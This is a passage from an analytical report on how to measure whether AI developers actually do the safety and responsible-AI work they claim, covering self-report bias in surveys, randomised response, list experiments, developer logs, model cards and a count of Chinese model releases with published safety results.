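The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because these organisations chose to take part and their scores were much more spread out, with 31% in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% of the panel. The practices they had implemented also differed from the panel's. Of these organisations, 53% had engaged business leaders on responsible AI, against 28% of the panel, but only 21% had recourse for members of the public, against 30%. Only 17% had oversight of self-learning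 or autonomous systems, against 23% of the panel.

Users of the tool rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average. Fifth Quadrant considers this close to their measured maturity and concludes that they are not overstating their progress. However, a rating out of 10 and a score based on a list of practices have no common scale, so one can't be used to confirm the other. The panel rated itself 7.4 on a similar question, although its average practice score was almost the same as that of the tool's users. The tool's users may have been more candid because people who want useful advice have little to gain from flattering their organisation. Organisations with doubts about their practices may also have been more likely to seek out the tool.

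### Why awareness can rise without practice

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who agreed they had a timely process for challenges rose by seven percentage points, while the share with recourse for the public did not change. Agreement may have risen because people have learned how a responsible organisation is supposed to describe itself. Two-thirds of respondents in 2024 had heard of the government's AI Ethics Principles, and Deng and colleagues cite a study in which these principles shaped Australian practitioners' awareness. The survey's statements use much the same language, so people who know the principles could be more likely to agree with the statements.

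Carrying out a practice takes skills as well as awareness. More than 120 of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was part of their job. In one study, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what they meant or whether they were appropriate. The Australian respondents were generous about their training too. Although 54% gave their organisation at least 8 out of 10 for training AI developers and deployers in ethical practices, only 24% required training for these staff.

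Time and authority are also scarce. Practitioners in the review struggled to keep documentation up to date while models changed quickly, and it was often unclear who was responsible for it. Compliance staff and product managers felt unprepared to turn broad goals into instructions that engineers could follow. The pace of deployment makes this harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but the infrastructure for responsible AI is not keeping up with deployment.

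Incentives can change what people do. Deng and colleagues report that some companies considered documentation quality when judging employees' performance, and that this kept practitioners documenting despite the work involved. But at the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, client deadlines took priority, and one developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory.

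That organisation had already tried training and coaching. Its data scientists still did the minimum, and when asked, one immediately replied that the project raised no responsible AI concerns. The researchers suspected that news coverage had led staff to associate such concerns with race and gender, and so to overlook other risks in their own work.

They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI. Some read surprising, detailed stories, written by a language model, about severe harm their own system might cause, while others read more generic stories. The first group spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. This suggests that some practitioners neglect safety work because they cannot picture their own system hurting anyone, though the experiment did not test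 whether anyone worked differently afterwards.

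## Surveys that ask people to admit bad practice, and how to get truer answers

The Australian index asks managers which good practices their organisations follow. A survey can also ask about bad practice, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. An admission of bad practice is usually more believable than a claim of good practice, but people have reasons not to admit it. Researchers have tried to measure and reduce concealment in surveys of psychologists, doctors, voters and taxpayers. Their results are about individuals, so they tell us more about surveying AI practitioners than about surveying companies.

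### A survey that rewarded honesty

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey of psychologists at major American universities. They emailed 5,964 people and got 2,155 responses (36%). The survey covered ten questionable research practices, from leaving measurements out of a paper to falsifying data. Several of these practices make a result look stronger than it is. An AI team might do the same by publishing only the tests its model passed.

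For each practice, respondents said whether they had ever done it, then estimated what percentage of other psychologists had and what percentage of those would admit it. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, they promised to give money to charity for each respondent. In the other, the size of the donation depended on how truthful the respondent's answers seemed under a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum.

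The truth serum rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is:

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

Suppose everyone predicts that 25% of respondents will admit to a practice, and 40% do. An admission then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and a denial scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own conduct as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who has engaged in the practice will tend to think it is more common than others believe, and so should expect an honest admission to score well.

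One weakness in this reasoning is that the truth serum rewards honesty only if everyone else is honest, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains. The researchers also did not show the psychologists the formula. They told them that an algorithm published in *Science* would assess their truthfulness, and gave them a link to the article. Any effect probably came from the belief that lying would cost a charity money, or simply from being asked to tell the truth, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

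| Practice | Admitted, ordinary version | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measurements out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

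Excluding falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. Admissions rose for nine of the ten practices, but after the researchers corrected for running ten tests, only the increases for claiming to have predicted a finding and for stopping early were statistically significant. The truth serum tended to raise admissions more for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if shame had been holding people back.

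Offering more answer options was a simpler change and had a larger effect. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently, some people limited to "yes" or "no" answered "no" about things they had done once or twice.

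The researchers also tried to estimate how many people had engaged in a practice without admitting it. If 20% admit to a practice, and respondents think that only half of those who have done it would admit it, the implied true share is 40%. The researchers averaged this figure with the admission rate and with respondents' direct guesses about their colleagues. For falsifying data, the average was 9%, about five times the share who admitted it.

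*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), which suggests running a similar survey in machine learning, reports that 67% of psychologists admitted to selective reporting and 54% to claiming they had predicted a finding. These figures are actually the averaged estimates. Even with the truth serum, only 50% and 35% admitted to these practices.

### What a "yes" admits to

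Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that many of the questions would make innocent people look guilty. A psychologist who runs dozens of extra checks cannot fit them all into a paper, and so must honestly answer "yes" when asked about leaving out any measurements. Fiedler and Schwarz reworded the question to cover only measurements "relevant for a finding", and made similar changes to six others.

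They also objected to treating the share of people who have ever done something as a measure of how common it is. Nearly everyone has told a lie, but that does not mean most statements are lies. In their own survey of 1,138 German psychologists, they asked those who admitted a practice how often they had done it. Although 47% had at some point claimed they had predicted an unexpected result, this had happened in only about 10% of published findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who admitted a practice was about five times its estimated frequency.

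Fewer German psychologists than American ones admitted to ever using the practices, even when the questions were worded the same. Fiedler and Schwarz declined to guess whether this reflected a difference between the countries or in how the surveys asked. Neither survey checked answers against records, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. But it is right to distinguish how many people have ever used a practice from how often they use it. *How Many Psychologists Use Questionable Research Practices?*, a later survey of 613 people, asked only about the previous 12 months and estimated that up to 24% of American psychologists had used such practices in that time. In the 2012 survey, more than 90% of those who completed it admitted to at least one practice over their careers.

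The same problem would arise in a survey of AI practitioners. If asked "Have you ever released a model without full safety testing?", an engineer who released a harmless spelling corrector in 2019 would answer yes, and so would everyone who thinks that no testing is ever full. It would be better to ask how many models the team released in the past year before finishing the tests in its own plan.

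### How large the bias is

Measuring concealment properly requires a record of what people did. In medicine, doctors' notes and prescriptions show whether doctors followed clinical guidelines. *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (Adams, Soumerai and colleagues, 1999) found 326 studies of whether clinicians followed guidelines, but only ten allowed a fair comparison between what clinicians reported and a more objective measure. Some of the ten used medical charts or prescriptions, and others sent actors to pose as patients. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 87% of the 37 comparisons in these studies. The median overstatement was 27 percentage points.

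Faulty memory, or doctors not writing down examinations they did, may explain some of this gap. But random mistakes would not push nearly all the results in the same direction, and missing notes can't explain the gaps in studies that used actors. Two of the five exceptions involved general practitioners who seemed not to know the guidelines. This fits the idea that knowing a standard encourages people to claim they meet it, as may have happened in Australia. Like AI practitioners, clinicians are skilled professionals reporting whether they follow published advice under time pressure.

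Political scientists have found smaller effects using list experiments, which conceal each person's answer by asking only how many items on a list apply to them. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined 264 comparisons between list experiments and direct questions. On average, direct questions produced figures about 4 percentage points lower where researchers had expected people to hide something, and 12 points higher where they had expected people to exaggerate. People under-reported selling their votes by about 8 points and over-reported support for authoritarian governments by about 14, but questions about prejudice showed little sign of bias.

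These averages probably miss part of the problem, because a list experiment only hides people's answers from the researcher. It does little to correct the answers of people who want to believe they are careful, and it does not correct for bad memory, which a comparison with records would reveal.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gathers studies that checked individual answers against records. The results ranged from Uganda, where 85% of businesses that had evaded tax denied it, to Norway, where people's answers about whether they had voted matched the electoral register 96% of the time. People seem to conceal most when the truth could get them into legal trouble.

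A 12-point bias would leave a safety survey informative, but much less so than it looks. If 30% of teams test their models for dangerous abilities, and all of them say so, a 12-point bias means that 42% of teams answer "yes". About 71% of those answers are true, and 17% of the teams that don't test say they do. With the 27-point gap found among clinicians, 57% of teams answer "yes", only 53% of those answers are true, and 39% of the teams that don't test say they do. The size of the bias among AI practitioners is unknown, but either figure is a more reasonable starting point than assuming that everyone is honest.

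### What makes a safety question sensitive

According to Blair and colleagues, sensitivity bias occurs only if the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks it could find out or guess the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects some bad consequence from giving a different one. The person in mind can be the respondent, answering to their own conscience. If any of these four conditions is missing, a direct question may work well.

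An engineer at an AI company may worry that a manager will recognise their answers, and that they could be denied a promotion or fired for admitting bad practice. A confidentiality agreement increases this fear. So does a law that requires the company to follow its own safety framework, because admitting that the team skipped a promised test could then be evidence of a violation.

Questions about common, forgivable lapses are less sensitive. Few people would fear admitting that their documentation is out of date if they think everybody's is. Questions about tools and procedures are also less risky to answer than questions about blame, so "Which tests did the team finish before release?" should get truer answers than "Did the team act irresponsibly?"

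The direction of the bias can differ between groups. People may exaggerate how much they test if their team prides itself on caution, or play down the time they spend on safety if it prides itself on speed. A higher rate of admissions isn't always more accurate, because an employee who is angry with the company could exaggerate its failures.

### Hiding the answer with a die

Randomised response protects people by making their answers partly random. Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965. Half a century later, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few uses of it.

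Suppose researchers ask 600 practitioners whether their team released a model in the past year before finishing its planned safety tests. Each person privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes", anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully.

On average, 100 people roll a 1, 100 roll a 6 and 400 answer the question. If the true share is 20%, 80 of the 400 say "yes". Together with the 100 forced answers, that makes 180 "yes" answers out of 600, or 30%. The researchers see only the 30%, and work backwards:

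observed share = (2/3) × true share + 1/6

true share = (3/2) × (observed share − 1/6) = (3/2) × (0.30 − 0.167) = 0.20

A "yes" doesn't prove that someone has worked on such a release, because they may have rolled a 1. But this protects them only partially. Of the 180 people who say "yes", 100 have worked on such a release, including 80 who answered the question and 20 who rolled a 1. A "yes" therefore raises the probability for that person from 20% to about 56%, and a nervous engineer may notice this.

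The method also fails if people ignore the die. An engineer whose team finished all its tests may roll a 1 and still refuse to say "yes", because it feels like a false confession. If all 80 people in that position refused, only 100 of the 600 would say "yes", and the formula would estimate the true share as zero.

Bursztyn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which randomised response raised reported rates of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. But researchers who checked the method's estimates against records found that their accuracy varied widely and was often poor. In one set of experiments, fewer than 23% of participants trusted the method to keep them anonymous, although more than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions. An elaborate procedure can also make a question seem more dangerous.

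### Hiding the answer in a total

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researchers randomly divide practitioners into two groups. The first group might see four harmless statements: that in the past year they have changed teams, attended a conference, worked with image data and written code. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, that their team released a model before finishing its planned safety tests.

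If the first group's average count is 2.10 and the second group's is 2.35, the sensitive statement must account for the difference:

2.35 − 2.10 = 0.25, or 25%

This works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others. The list also needs some statements that are true of few people, because anyone who reports a count of five has admitted that every statement is true of them.

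Counting mistakes can be a serious problem. In the Ugandan tax study, the list method raised the rate of false admissions from 5% to about 18%, apparently because some respondents misunderstood the task. Bursztyn and colleagues found one other study with individual records, on voting, and the list method was less accurate than a direct question there too. AI practitioners probably follow such instructions better than the average person, but they may be just as impatient.

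### The price of hiding answers

Both methods protect respondents by adding noise, which makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, a true share of 20% and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are:

direct question: √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = 0.028

randomised response: (3/2) × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.049

list experiment: √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.141

| Method | Standard error with 200 respondents | Respondents needed to match the direct question |
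|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Randomised response | 4.9 points | about 590 |
| List experiment | 14.1 points | 5,000 |

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so an estimate of 25% from a list experiment would be consistent with almost anything from zero to a little over 50%. Such a result would be nearly useless for deciding whether a problem is rare or widespread.

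A biased answer can still be closer to the truth than a very noisy one. In this example, the list experiment does better on average only if the direct question is wrong by more than about 14 points, which is more than the average exaggeration in the political surveys. For randomised response, the threshold is about 4 points, provided that people follow the instructions for the die roll. The list experiment's threshold is lower in larger surveys. The *Errata* to Blair, Coppock and Moor's article put it at 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents and 3.9 points with 2,000.

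Frontier developers employ relatively few people, and only some of them know whether a particular model went through its safety tests. Indirect questioning methods would add random error even if a survey reached all of those people. If a company had 200 relevant staff and all of them answered honestly, a direct question would have no sampling error. Randomised response would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points because of the dice, and a list experiment would have one of about 14 points because staff are randomly divided into groups.

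A double list experiment can recover some of the lost precision. Everyone sees two lists, and the researchers randomly choose which one contains the sensitive statement for each respondent. This halves the variance, which would reduce the standard error in the example from 14 points to 10. That is still too imprecise for a survey of one company's staff, but it might be acceptable for a survey of the whole industry.

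No published survey of AI companies' staff seems to have used randomised response, a list experiment or a truth serum to ask about safety work. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments in AI research, but its respondents are AI models. The practitioner surveys by Baldassarre and colleagues and Kallina and colleagues relied on anonymity and direct questions. *GhostCite* (2026), which surveyed researchers about careless citation, comes somewhat closer. It included two opposite statements, one about often copying references without checking them and one about meticulously verifying them. Three of the 97 respondents agreed with both and were excluded. This check catches people who answer carelessly, but not those who lie consistently.

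### Simpler ways to get better answers

Respondents need to be anonymous and to believe that they are. Removing names isn't always enough. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. At an AI company, a job title, team and starting year could easily do the same. An outside organisation should run the survey, collect only the personal details it needs and publish no results for very small groups. Long assurances of secrecy can make people wonder what they should be afraid of, so a short, specific explanation of who will see the answers is probably better. Using an interviewer can also make answers less truthful. In a Norwegian experiment, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, against 2.8% of those who answered online.

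Respondents are less prone to wishful thinking when questions cover **one named system and a set period**. Kallina and colleagues asked practitioners to answer most questions about one system they had worked on, so that they would report experiences rather than ideals. Respondents who choose the system themselves may pick the one they are proudest of, so researchers can ask about the team's most recent release instead. They can also ask how many releases went through a test, since a number is harder to exaggerate than a "yes".

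It is easy to try forgiving wording, such as beginning a question by saying that teams often run out of time for testing. But the evidence that this produces truer answers is mixed, and a clumsy introduction can draw attention to the embarrassment it is meant to relieve, or suggest that the researcher expects a confession.

**Asking about colleagues** removes the need to confess, but people can report only what they have seen. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate how often scientists used each questionable practice across all their hypothesis tests. Their estimates nearly matched the share of psychologists in the 2012 survey who admitted ever having used it, although the frequency should have been far lower. The students were presumably guessing from a general impression. An engineer can more reliably say whether a neighboring team delayed its last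 release to finish a test. Researchers must also avoid counting the same event several times, since five colleagues may all describe one skipped test.

**Asking several people on each team** can expose answers that rest on one person's ignorance or optimism. In the earlier example of 1,000 teams, 300 tested and 60% of the others claimed to, and a single "yes" was true about 40% of the time. If two members of each team answered independently, about 271 testing teams and 252 non-testing teams would give two "yes" answers, so 52% of the teams with two "yes" answers would have tested. The gain is smaller in practice because teammates share a manager, an employer and often the same misconceptions. Disagreement may be more useful than agreement because it identifies the teams that researchers should ask again.

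**Asking for a document** lets respondents look something up instead of judging their own conduct. A respondent who says the team tested its last model can give the date of the test report, the number of tests and the name of the test the model did worst on. Someone who ticked "yes" out of habit will struggle to do this. Uploading the report would be stronger proof, but it could reveal who the respondent is and break a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can make uploading optional, or check a random subsample of answers against records and use the result to correct the rest.

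### When a company writes the answer

Most of these methods do not work when a company's lawyers or press officers write the answer. Randomised response and list experiments protect individuals by hiding who did what, but a company's official reply has the company's name on it. There are also too few companies to produce a precise estimate. If the nine that received the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire took part in a list experiment with the same spread of counts, the standard error would be about 67 percentage points.

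Forgiving wording is meant to ease guilt, but a lawyer who drafts a company's reply may have nothing personal to confess, and the lawyer's job is to protect the company. A donation to charity is trivial beside the cost of a lawsuit. Asking several informants does not help either if the company sends all their answers through the same office.

Specific questions still have some value, because a company that did not finish its tests is unlikely to invent a date for them. But it can describe the tests it did finish, say that it takes safety seriously, or leave the question blank.

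## Developers' accounts beside their logs, repositories and releases

Practitioners can misjudge their own work even when they have nothing to hide. Two studies measured such errors by comparing programmers' beliefs about their work with a closer record of it. Neither study was about AI safety, but both involved skilled people describing routine technical work, and one was about testing.

### Programmers who overestimated their testing

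*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,443 programmers for two and a half years, ending in March 2017. The programmers installed a plugin in their development environment, the program in which they write and run code. The plugin logged when they read or typed in a file, whether the file contained tests or ordinary code, and when they ran a test. It stopped counting time after 16 seconds without activity.

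Most of the programmers used a version of the plugin that also prompted them, when they registered a project, to estimate how they divided their time between tests and ordinary code. On average they estimated that testing took about half, but the logs showed 28%. They had little reason to lie, because they had just installed a tool that would show them the real figure. Many were probably repeating a rule of thumb, since Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975 that testing takes half of development time, and programmers still widely believe it.

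Part of the gap may arise because the plugin did not record tests that people ran from the command line, tests that ran automatically on a shared server, or time spent clicking through an app to look for faults. Beller and colleagues assume that work outside the development environment splits in about the same ratio as work inside it, which seems doubtful for anyone who tests mainly by hand. Programmers also answered the question at the start of a project, so their answers were partly forecasts.

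The study also checked programmers' claims to use test-driven development, in which a programmer first writes a test that fails and then just enough code to make it pass. The researchers turned this definition into a pattern they could search for in the logs. The strict pattern was hard to follow in practice, so they added a lenient one that let programmers skip test runs whose result they already knew. Even so, programmers followed the method in only 12% of the projects where they claimed to use it, and then only to a small degree. Across 594 projects, 16 people used it for more than a fifth of their changes.

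That 12% is the share of "yes" answers that were true. Calculating the false positive rate would also require knowing how many programmers neither used the method nor claimed to. Some programmers may have understood the term differently, as earlier research found developers who took it to mean any automated testing, but Beller and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the mismatch. They think it more likely that people skip steps, run out of time or see no need for the method on a given piece of work. A practitioner who says "we follow our safety testing procedure" could be wrong for the same reasons.

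The programmers were not typical. The researchers advertised the plugin partly through its reports on testing, which would have attracted people who care about testing, and a tenth of the users supplied 80% of the data. Programmers who care less about testing may well test even less, but we can't tell whether they would also overestimate how much they test by more.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

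*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI programming tools that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, mostly fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task, allowing it for 136 of the 246 tasks and not for the other 110.

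On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut task time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Comparing two tasks is easier than judging the effect of a tool, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Similarly, if a survey asks practitioners whether a safety review made their model safer, they know that the review happened but not how safe the model would have been without it.

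The "actual" times were also self-reported. Developers reported how long they spent on each task, and the researchers partly checked these times against screen recordings. They labelled 143 hours of video, 29% of the total working time. For their detailed analysis of how developers spent their time, they dropped any task where the recording and the reported time differed by more than 20%. The study therefore mostly compares two kinds of self-report from the same people. Developers' reports on single tasks, made soon after the work, added up to the opposite result from their overall impression at the end. This is another reason for surveys of safety work to ask about one release at a time.

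METR found the slowdown among experts using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew well. It later repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial seemed to finish tasks in about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. METR also warned that the new data were unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Developers who report a speedup today may well be right, but those in the first trial reported a similar speedup when AI had slowed them down.

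Written records can reduce such errors. Beller and colleagues cite research in which people became quite accurate when they had records of how their earlier predictions turned out. This supports asking practitioners to check written records before they answer, even if no researcher sees those records.

### A log needs interpreting too

Researchers usually have to infer what they want to measure from what software happens to record. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used anonymised logs from JetBrains, a company that makes development environments, to compare the same devices in October 2022 and October 2024. The logs did not record whether programmers were reusing code, so the researchers counted how often programmers pasted in text from outside. To measure task switching, they counted returns to the development environment from another window, though a programmer could have left to read documentation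 or to answer a friend's message. The researchers call such logs complex and noisy, and say they were looking for patterns of change rather than causes.

Logs of safety work would raise similar problems. A server log might show that a test of a model's ability to write malicious software ran for six hours on a certain date. This would be good evidence that the test took place, but not that anyone read the results or delayed a release because of them. If a team restarted a test ten times because it kept crashing, a simple count of runs would also make the team look especially careful.

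### Documentation and tests in repositories

Repositories are easier to study than logs because many are public. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models. People filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A reader would look for safety problems in the last two. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the current generation of models and the laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

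A developer that leaves a limitations section empty may have studied the limitations and reported the results in a paper, or may never have studied them. A completed section gives outsiders claims to check, but it is a self-report and does not show that those claims are true.

Test files are stronger evidence than descriptions, because somebody had to write code that checks something. However, Beller and colleagues found that programmers rarely ran tests in their development environment, even when the project contained them. Some tests were also of little use. In two of the four environments studied, 40% of test cases always passed, so running the other 60% would have caught every failure. On average, 12% of a project's test cases were "flaky", meaning they could pass and then fail without any change to the code. A researcher who counted test files would have given all of these tests the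 same weight as any others.

The same could happen with a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Its code can be in a repository while the finished product runs without it. To check whether the product uses the filter, a researcher would need to see how the company configured the product, or send the product requests that the filter should block.

A file's value as evidence depends largely on how easily someone could produce it without doing the work. A security policy file, which tells people how to report a vulnerability, takes a minute to copy from a template. A history of dated test runs, including failures and the changes that followed them, is hard to produce without running the tests.

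Results also depend on which repositories researchers choose. They often pick popular ones because these are active and easy to find. The projects in METR's trial had an average of 23,000 stars (users' marks of approval) and about 1.1 million lines of code, along with demanding rules for accepting changes. Few projects are like this, so the share of popular projects with safety tests would probably overstate the share among all projects. Sampling every upload instead gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use. Liang and colleagues found that most of the heavily downloaded models had cards, so an average over all uploads would understate how common documentation is among the models people use most.

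### The count of 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis counted releases by nine Chinese companies using a stricter standard than whether a model card existed. According to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, the count included only specific published results tied to a particular version of a model, so a general promise to test would not have counted. The results could be about harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

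| Safety results | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Matched, and public by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched, and published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 matched results, nine were early, 16 were late and six have no stated timing. Another 13 releases had neither a matched result nor a finding of no disclosure. These 13 may have come with safety information that SemiAnalysis could not tie to one version.

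Antipov reports that only four of the nine results public by launch covered behavioural safety, which is roughly how a model responds when someone asks for something harmful. Only three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or create biological risks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. The published evidence that these companies tested for dangerous abilities before release is therefore limited to three documents at best.

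Late publication is harder to interpret. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A company may have finished its tests before launch and taken six weeks to write them up, or it may have started testing only after the public had access. Readers could tell which from the dates of the test runs, but not from the date of the report.

Old and minor releases probably do not explain most of the missing results. The count does treat all releases alike, and many of the 857 releases from nine companies, about 95 each on average, were presumably small or slightly altered versions that a company would not test from scratch. But 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, also had no published results, and these models are developing faster than the rest.

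Private testing is a more serious objection, and there is evidence that it happens. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter about Chinese AI, notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that the institute has anonymised most of the results. Readers therefore can't tell which models did badly, and CAICT could have tested a released model without publishing a result under its name.

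Chinese rules give companies little reason to publish such results. Antipov describes regulation that deals mainly with applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and that does not require tests of the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. To satisfy these rules, a company could check a chatbot service carefully before launch without publishing a report on the underlying model.

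On this evidence alone, the companies may have tested anywhere from 3.6% to 100% of their releases. The count also can't show whether Chinese companies publish less than American ones, because that would require counting American releases by the same rules.

### Why a missing report can mean little

Finding a published report can justify a much larger change in a reader's beliefs than finding none. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 developers test for dangerous abilities and 20% of those publish a report, which gives 60 genuine reports. Suppose 1% of the 700 who do not test also publish something that looks like a report, perhaps one about an older model, which adds seven. Of the 67 developers with a report, 60 tested, so finding a report raises the probability that a developer tested from 30% to about 90%. Of the 933 without one, 240 tested, so finding none lowers the probability only from 30% to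 about 26%.

If 90% of the developers who test published their results, only about 4% of the developers without a report (30 of 723) would have tested. A law that requires publication can therefore make the lack of a report informative, provided most developers obey it.

A security policy file is easy to copy, so having one is weak evidence that a developer is careful. If 90% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones have the file, its absence is stronger evidence of carelessness, because careless developers are three times as likely to lack it.

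### Correcting a survey with a sample of checks

Researchers can rarely check every answer in a survey, but they can check some and use the errors they find to correct the rest. In the earlier example, 705 of 1,000 teams say that they test their models for dangerous abilities. The researchers choose 200 of these 1,000 teams at random and check their test logs. They find that 60 tested, and 57 of those had said so, which gives a true positive rate, s, of 0.95. The other 140 did not test, but 84 had said that they did, which gives a false positive rate, f, of 0.6.

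The "yes" answers in the whole survey are a mixture of true and false ones:

observed share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the same formula as before:

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

true share = (0.705 − 0.6) / (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.105 / 0.35 = 0.30

The researchers did not need the formula here, because the checks alone give the same estimate of 30% (60 of 200 teams). When the checked teams are a random sample of those surveyed, the formula can make the estimate worse, because it magnifies chance differences between the 200 teams and the full 1,000. Its standard error here is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the checks alone.

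It is better to correct the "yes" and "no" answers separately. Of the 141 checked teams that said "yes", 57 tested, or about 40%. Of the 59 that said "no", three tested, or about 5%. Applying these rates to all 705 "yes" answers and 295 "no" answers gives an estimate of about 300 teams that tested (285 plus 15). This is slightly more precise than using the checks alone, but the 800 unchecked answers add only about as much information as 22 more checks would, because so many of the "yes" answers are false. If 10% of the teams that didn't test had said "yes", instead of 60%, the unchecked answers would add as much as about 226 checks.

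The formula is useful when a survey has no checks of its own and researchers have to borrow s and f from another study, but it works well only if the two rates are far apart. The following table assumes that 30% of teams test and that s is 0.95. The last column shows how far the corrected estimate moves if the observed share is off by two percentage points.

| False positive rate, f | s − f | Share saying "yes" | Error in the corrected estimate |
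|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 35.5% | 2.4 points |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 70.5% | 5.7 points |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 84.5% | 13.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 91.5% | 40 points |

The result is unstable because the formula divides by s − f. If teams that do not test say "yes" nearly as often as teams that do, the survey answers barely distinguish the two groups. The difference s − f is then close to zero, and small sampling errors cause large changes in the result. If s and f are equal, the formula would divide by zero, so no correction is possible.

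Uncertainty about f makes the corrected share even less reliable. If researchers estimated f from 140 teams, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from about 9% to 43%, even if s and the observed share were exactly right. An f of 75% would give a corrected share of minus 22.5%, an impossible result showing that at least one of the numbers was wrong for this survey. Most mistaken values of f are harder to notice because they produce plausible results.

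Error rates from one group may be badly wrong for another. Suppose researchers find that f is 0.6 at large companies and use it to correct a survey of startups, in which 62% of teams say they test. With s still at 0.95, the corrected share of teams that test is about 6%. If f is actually 0.4 among startups, perhaps because they feel less pressure to appear careful, the true share is 40%.

Error rates differ between groups. In Beller and colleagues' research, professional programmers overestimated the time they spent on testing nearly twofold, while students overestimated theirs threefold. Programmers who used Android Studio, a tool for building phone apps, spent 51% of their time on tests, close to the share that the average programmer in the study claimed. That group had only 71 people, so the result could be due to chance, but adjusting their answers by the overall error rate would have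 replaced a roughly accurate figure with a wrong one.

Researchers also need permission to look at records, and teams with something to hide are less likely to give it. As a result, f is probably too low among the teams that agree, which makes the corrected share too high. Choosing teams at random does not help much if half of them refuse. If researchers ask for permission before the survey and choose which teams to check only after it, they can at least compare the answers of teams that agreed with those of teams that did not.

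The records also have to be complete. If 60 of the 300 teams that test keep no logs, researchers will wrongly count them among the teams that do not test. Their honest "yes" answers will look false, the measured f will rise to about 63%, and the corrected share will be 24%, which is the share of teams with a log. Further checking against the same logs would not bring it closer to 30%.

This kind of correction suits surveys of many practitioners or companies. Frontier developers' claims have to be checked one at a time, because there are too few of these developers to estimate an error rate and an adjusted average would not show which company had given a false answer.

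## Scoring companies on what they disclose: the White House commitments and the AI Safety Index

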